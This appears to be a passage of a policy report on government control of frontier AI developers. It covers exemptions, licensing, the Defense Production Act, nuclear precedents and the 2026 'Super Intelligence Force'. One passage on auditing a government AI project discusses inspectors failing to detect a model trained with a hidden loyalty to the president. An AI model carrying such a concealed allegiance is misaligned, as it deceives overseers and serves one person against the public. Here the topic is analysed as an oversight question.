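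People who suspected government surveillance had little chance of challenging it in the ordinary courts. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance law because the challengers could not show that the government was watching them. In June Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents that revealed the phone records programme. An appeals court found the programme unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it that year, but they acted only after an insider had broken the law to expose it. If AI did most of the analysts' work, there might be no insider to expose such a programme.

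Judges are also reluctant to interfere during a war. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while it considered the case. The court weighed the financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

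A president can weaken the other checks. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* notes that Trump has also told federal contractors to notify the White House and work with it when Congress asks them for information. That could make it harder for legislators to learn from an AI company how the government is using the company's models.

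Courts can still order governments to preserve evidence. In November 2026 Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Defense Department to keep the records of Project Meridian, an advisory group on military technology whose leaders include Elon Musk. She called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The order did not open the group's meetings, and the lawsuit continues.

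### Do governments need the exemptions?

Supporters of national security exemptions argue that ordinary AI rules would help an enemy. If an army had to publish its test results, a rival could learn which conditions confuse the army's drones. An incident report about a hacking tool might reveal the target, and a long approval process could leave soldiers worse equipped than an opponent who ignored the rules. Supporters can also point out that armed forces already have to obey the laws of war.

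These are good reasons to keep some information from the public, but weaker reasons to exempt a government from testing its systems or reporting failures to anyone. Britain already allows secrecy in surveillance while requiring outside review. Under a 2016 law, a minister's warrant to intercept communications normally needs approval from a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge who can read the secret evidence. The commissioner depends on the agency for that evidence, so the system works badly if the agency misleads them, but it does let someone outside the government refuse a warrant before the surveillance begins.

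Congress could apply the same idea to AI. A federal laboratory that trained a frontier model could run the same safety tests as a company and send its incident reports to an inspector general and the intelligence committees instead of publishing them. This would require inspectors whom a president could not easily dismiss and enough technical staff to understand the reports.

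## Would government control of frontier AI reduce the danger?

A government can control much of what a frontier AI developer does without owning the company. Nationalisation usually means that the state takes over a company or a whole industry. In soft nationalisation, private shareholders keep the company while the state gains control step by step, through reporting rules, security demands, contracts and limits on customers. The private actors in this section are frontier developers, though a government might also want control to keep their models from malicious users.

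The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the likely path toward government control in the United States. Officials would start by demanding information, such as test results and details of large computing clusters. They would then require permission for some training runs and releases. Later they would move selected work into secure facilities and claim priority in using a company's chips. They would seriously consider seizing a company only if all this failed or a crisis struck.

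### Five degrees of control

| Measure | What it changes | Danger it reduces most | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A developer needs permission to train or release some models | Racing between licensed companies | Officials can favour or punish a company |
| Security rules and embedded officials | The state sets standards and puts staff inside the company | Theft and hidden accidents | More secrecy |
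| Compelled priority | The company must serve government orders first | A company's power to refuse the state | The executive gains powerful AI without a new vote in Congress |
| Single public-private project | Companies pool staff and chips under joint direction | Racing at home | One group controls the best AI, and foreign rivals speed up |
| Full ownership | The state owns and runs the developer | Company power and the pursuit of profit | No independent owner can refuse an unlawful order |

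A licence that required Alder and Birch to finish the same tests would remove much of what each gained by hurrying, as long as the regulator was willing to refuse it. Amodei now suggests letting the government block training or releases, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. David Sacks replied that big developers can afford the fixed costs of Amodei's plan but makers of small custom models cannot. Congress could address most of that objection by licensing only the largest developers, though small firms would then be exempt. A licence would also do nothing to slow developers in other countries.

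Security rules address theft most directly. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If he is right, a company that cuts corners to stay ahead of China also speeds up China. He suggests that Congress make companies fix the problem before they train more powerful models. The rules could require isolated networks, background checks and limits on how fast data can leave a building.

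Officials could also work inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they can walk into the control room and ask questions. A resident inspector at OpenAI might have seen the security alert of 27 June and asked why the test was still running. But if the government also classified what its inspectors saw, outside researchers could no longer publish accounts of such failures, and background checks would exclude some of the foreign researchers the companies rely on.

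The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies put national defence contracts ahead of other work. If hackers shut down part of the electricity grid and the government needed a tenth of a developer's chips to find the flaw they used, an order under the Act could make the developer's other customers wait. It is much less clear that the Act could force a company to remove a model's safeguards, as Hegseth threatened to do to Anthropic. Making companies put government work first would not reduce racing, and might increase it, because a government that depends on the best model has a reason to want a better one.

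### Shares, vetoes and seizures

A government can also own just part of a company. The Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 the president showed interest in public stakes in leading AI developers. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocked Republicans for giving the government parts of private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists.

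A public stake in an AI company doesn't necessarily give the government control over it. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim describes proposals for non-voting shares, which would give citizens part of the profits, and for golden shares, which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. Of the two, only golden shares could let a government stop a dangerous release, though they wouldn't give it any profit.

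Kim's own model is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that produces electricity. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to take over a government dam and factories on the Tennessee River, but Congress refused and later gave the authority control of the dam. A similar body for AI could own data centres and let universities, hospitals and small companies use them. That would reduce dependence on a few companies without giving the state a monopoly, but it would also add another buyer competing for chips.

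The law makes full seizure much harder than the softer measures. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled two months later that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Even with that authority, the government would have to pay the owners fair compensation under the Constitution. A president can use export controls and emergency economic powers without a vote in Congress, as Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out. A president who wants to act quickly will therefore tend to choose the measures that Congress has the least say over.

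### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest American precedent for full government control is nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the wartime bomb programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The government owned all the fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that produced it. Information about making or using this material was secret from the moment it existed until the commission released it. Anyone who disclosed it with intent to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

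Private organisations still did much of the work of making nuclear weapons. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, but neither could decide to sell a bomb.

The government's nuclear monopoly limited company power far better than it prevented theft or an arms race. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union while the army still ran the programme, and the Soviets tested a close copy in August 1949. That autumn the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners agreed. Truman overruled them in January 1950, largely because he feared the Soviet Union would build one first.

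Secrecy also hid harm to the public. In December 1949 Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air as part of a secret military experiment. People who lived nearby did not learn of it until 1986.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. Congress wanted a nuclear power industry, so it made the commission responsible for both promoting the industry and keeping it safe. In 1956 the commission's safety committee advised that there was not yet enough evidence that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission approved construction anyway and at first kept the advice from the public. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, although no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

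Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the safety of civilian reactors, and a separate agency took over research and weapons. That work passed to the Department of Energy in 1977. The split gave private power stations an independent regulator but left the government largely supervising its own weapons plants. In 1989 the FBI raided one of these plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

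A government that owned shares in an AI developer could face the same conflict as the old commission. Suppose it held 10% of a company worth $1 trillion. If its safety regulator delayed a new model and the share price fell by a tenth, the government would lose $10 billion on paper. Officials who hoped to spend that money would have a reason to pressure the regulator.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

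In 1946 the government already owned the bomb factories, so Congress did not have to take them from private investors. Frontier AI companies belong to shareholders, and their researchers can move to another company or country, whereas bomb designers in 1946 had no private employer to go to.

Unlike hydrogen bombs, AI also has a huge civilian market, and a hospital can use the same model as an army. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a similar point about his company's chips, which people use for video games and medical imaging. According to The Cairo Review, he said he recommends them to his family but "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". Huang has an interest in making this argument because he wants to keep selling chips abroad, but he is right that nuclear-style secrecy would do far more harm in AI than it does in nuclear weapons. If Congress made all information about advanced models secret,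 it would close down products that millions of people use.

The years after 1954 are a better guide for frontier AI than the government's earlier nuclear monopoly, because the state then had to decide how to supervise private companies that had customers. The Detroit reactor shows the danger of giving that job to an agency that also wants the industry to succeed.

### Expertise or control

In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) explain why governments keep changing their minds about private experts. A state wants companies skilled enough to build the best technology, but it also wants to stop them from doing poor work, building things it doesn't want or letting rivals have the results. Johansen and Kruck argue that a state cannot maximize both skill and control.

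Suppose an army hires a start-up to build a drone. If officers must approve every design change, the start-up will find it hard to misuse the technology, but its best engineers may leave and the drone may take five years. Without that oversight, the army may have an excellent drone in one year and then discover that the start-up has sold similar software abroad.

A state loosens its control over companies when fast technological change makes it depend more on their skills, and tightens it when strong rivalry with another country makes mistakes and leaks more damaging. When both pressures are strong, the theory predicts that the state will keep using companies but impose strict rules on them. Johansen and Kruck tested this on American policy towards autonomous weapons and found that the policy fell into four periods.

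| Period | Technological change | Rivalry with China | How the state sought control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Shared projects with companies |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Voluntary guidelines and light contract rules |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | More research and staff inside the military |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Strict rules for companies |

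They measured rivalry partly by military spending. The United States spent about 13 times as much as China in the 1990s, about seven times as much in 2010 and 3.7 times as much in 2015. They measured technological change by patents and the computing power used to train AI. The number of AI patents granted or sought each year almost tripled between 2000 and 2010, stayed level for much of the next decade, and rose by 62.7% between 2021 and 2022.

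Each approach disappointed the government, which then tried another. In the second period the army relied heavily on Boeing to manage Future Combat Systems, a plan for networks of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Officials struggled to oversee a contractor that knew more than they did, and the army eventually cancelled the programme. In the third period the military tried to build up its own expertise, but companies were better at attracting skilled staff. The navy planned a combat drone, kept changing the requirements, and ended up developing a refuelling drone instead. The government then turned to stricter rules, including bans on selling advanced AI chips to China and on agencies buying Chinese drones.

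Party politics explains these changes less well. The light approach began under George W. Bush and continued under Barack Obama, in-house work expanded most under Donald Trump, and strict regulation came under Joe Biden. If ideology had been the main cause, Trump, a Republican, would be expected to have left innovation to companies.

The theory may fit the cases too neatly. Johansen and Kruck studied one country and one kind of weapon, and the fit depends heavily on how they classified each period. They call technological change in the mid to late 2010s moderate, although an AI system beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 and Google researchers published the design behind today's chatbots in 2017. They also place the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons in the third period, but the department first issued it in 2012.

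The events of 2026 are a useful test of the theory because both pressures are now very strong. The theory predicts strict rules, and the government did use compulsory powers when it wanted military access or feared foreign users. But it settled for a voluntary accord on accidents that endanger the public. Johansen and Kruck wrote about military innovation, so this doesn't refute them, but it suggests that rivalry leads a government to control what companies might withhold from it or let foreigners have, and much less to control the risks they impose on the public.

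Their third period is the best warning against having the state run frontier AI itself. The obvious counterexample, the Manhattan Project, recruited many of the best physicists alive, but it did so during a world war, when no company was offering them a fortune to work on something else.

### One project or several?

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start its own project to build superintelligence. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

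The best safety argument for a single project is that it would have more time for safety work. Suppose the leading American developer is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. It can spend only one month on extra safety work without losing its lead. If all the American companies merged, the combined project could spend up to nine months.

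That advantage depends on how China responds. If the Chinese government doubled its spending and cut the American lead to four months, the project would gain only three months over the private leader. It would gain nothing if Chinese spies stole its best model. A merged project would have fewer sites to guard and could borrow the government's counterintelligence staff, but a successful thief would get everything at once. The project's directors might also use the extra months to build a larger lead.

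A single project might also make a treaty easier, because foreign inspectors would have only one organisation to watch. Supporters also argue on grounds of legitimacy. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that society cannot leave in the hands of oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every technological revolution produces calls for central control in the name of safety or jobs. This is fair as history but doesn't settle the matter, because society did put nuclear weapons under central control, and few people would now hand them to companies.

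Ackerman's argument is strong against company power but weak against presidential power. Torges counts an alliance between a head of government and the leading AI company as one of the two main routes to a seizure of power, and a single project would create that alliance by law. The project would also remove the competitors that a government or a company's customers could turn to. If it trained its model badly, nobody else would have an equally capable model to check it with.

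China might treat the project as a military threat even if its founders cared only about safety. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already see the Anthropic dispute, and the company's engineers working inside the National Security Agency, as proof that the US government puts its security demands above a company's values. Americans make a similar mistake when they assume that the Chinese government already runs China's private AI companies.

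China's government has been cautious about taking ownership of AI companies. It can direct them through licences, data rules, state purchasing and access to computing power, so it has little need to seize them, and a takeover might drive away the engineers who made them successful. This caution is some evidence that nationalisation drives away expertise, although a government that can direct a company without owning it loses little by leaving it privately owned.

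Heavy American control could also push users towards Chinese models. A Brazilian bank that saw the US government switch off Fable 5 may prefer an open-weight model that nobody can take away. Malicious users want such models for the same reason, so tighter American control could enlarge the market for models that no government controls.

### Could anyone restrain a government project?

Some researchers accept that a central project may happen and want to limit it from the start. They propose giving Congress and the courts access to the most capable models, letting outsiders audit the training, and making sure no single person can command the project.

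Giving several branches of government access to the models would help only if they could check them independently. Suppose, as an invented example, that each team of inspectors has a 50% chance of missing a hidden loyalty to the president. Three teams using different methods, with independent errors, would all miss it 12.5% of the time. If all three relied on the same test, written by the project's own staff, they might all miss it 50% of the time, the same as a single team.

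The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the US nuclear programme, with nine members from each chamber of Congress, and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it fully informed. The committee had substantial power and saw secret material. But it became one of the nuclear industry's strongest supporters, and other legislators had too little information to challenge it. Outside auditors of a government AI programme would need security clearances, and the executive they were auditing would normally decide who got one. Congress could give that decision to a court or to a panel that the president could not dismiss.

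Rules against one-person control are easier to apply to junior staff than to a president. The American military requires two people for many tasks involving nuclear weapons, so that a lone officer cannot misuse one, but the president alone can order a nuclear strike. An AI project could require several officials to approve a change to a model's instructions, but that rule would do little to constrain a president who could fire and replace them all. A stronger rule would require consent from someone the president did not appoint, such as a judge or an opposition leader. Getting that consent would be slow in an emergency, so Congress might have to let urgent defensive uses begin without it and require approval within a day or two.

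### The Super Intelligence Force

The US government had not nationalised a frontier developer by early December 2026, but it had moved further towards soft nationalisation. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 but went further in 2026. He recalled two of Anthropic's models and arranged for officials to see some new models before release. Claw Times, relaying an article in The Atlantic, reports that the administration has explored several legal ways to direct or commandeer the leading laboratories. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization", which The Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning.

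On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the military. He instead created a task force of officials. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not work as an AI research laboratory.

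The Super Intelligence Force's members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. All of them belong to the executive branch or to an agency whose leaders the president appoints.

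The force has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do. Its charter also requires it to review how companies and agencies report hacks and other incidents, and to suggest improvements under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. That could help with delays like the one after the Medicare breach, but a body limited to existing powers can't create a licensing system.

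Trump told the force to keep America ahead in AI and also protect the public, a dual role like the one Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission in 1954. Clayton is most worried about falling behind, and told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he also rejected a pause because other countries would carry on. He may be right about other countries, but a regulator that starts from that position will find it hard to tell the leading American company to stop.

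The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. When the task force asks, prosecutors should tell it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. This could prevent two offices from pursuing the same case. It also gives political appointees advance notice of cases against companies that the White House may want to protect or punish.

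On 3 December Clayton's group met the six companies that signed the White House accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they don't add a penalty if it hasn't.

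Congress would have to pass any compulsory rules. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of the 435 in the House when the new Congress meets in January, according to Wiblin. Even if every Democrat supported a licensing law, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks that would be hard at today's level of concern, but he expects wide support for narrower measures, such as protecting model weights from theft and tightening export controls. These would make it harder for China to catch up, and would require an American company to slow down only if its security was poor.
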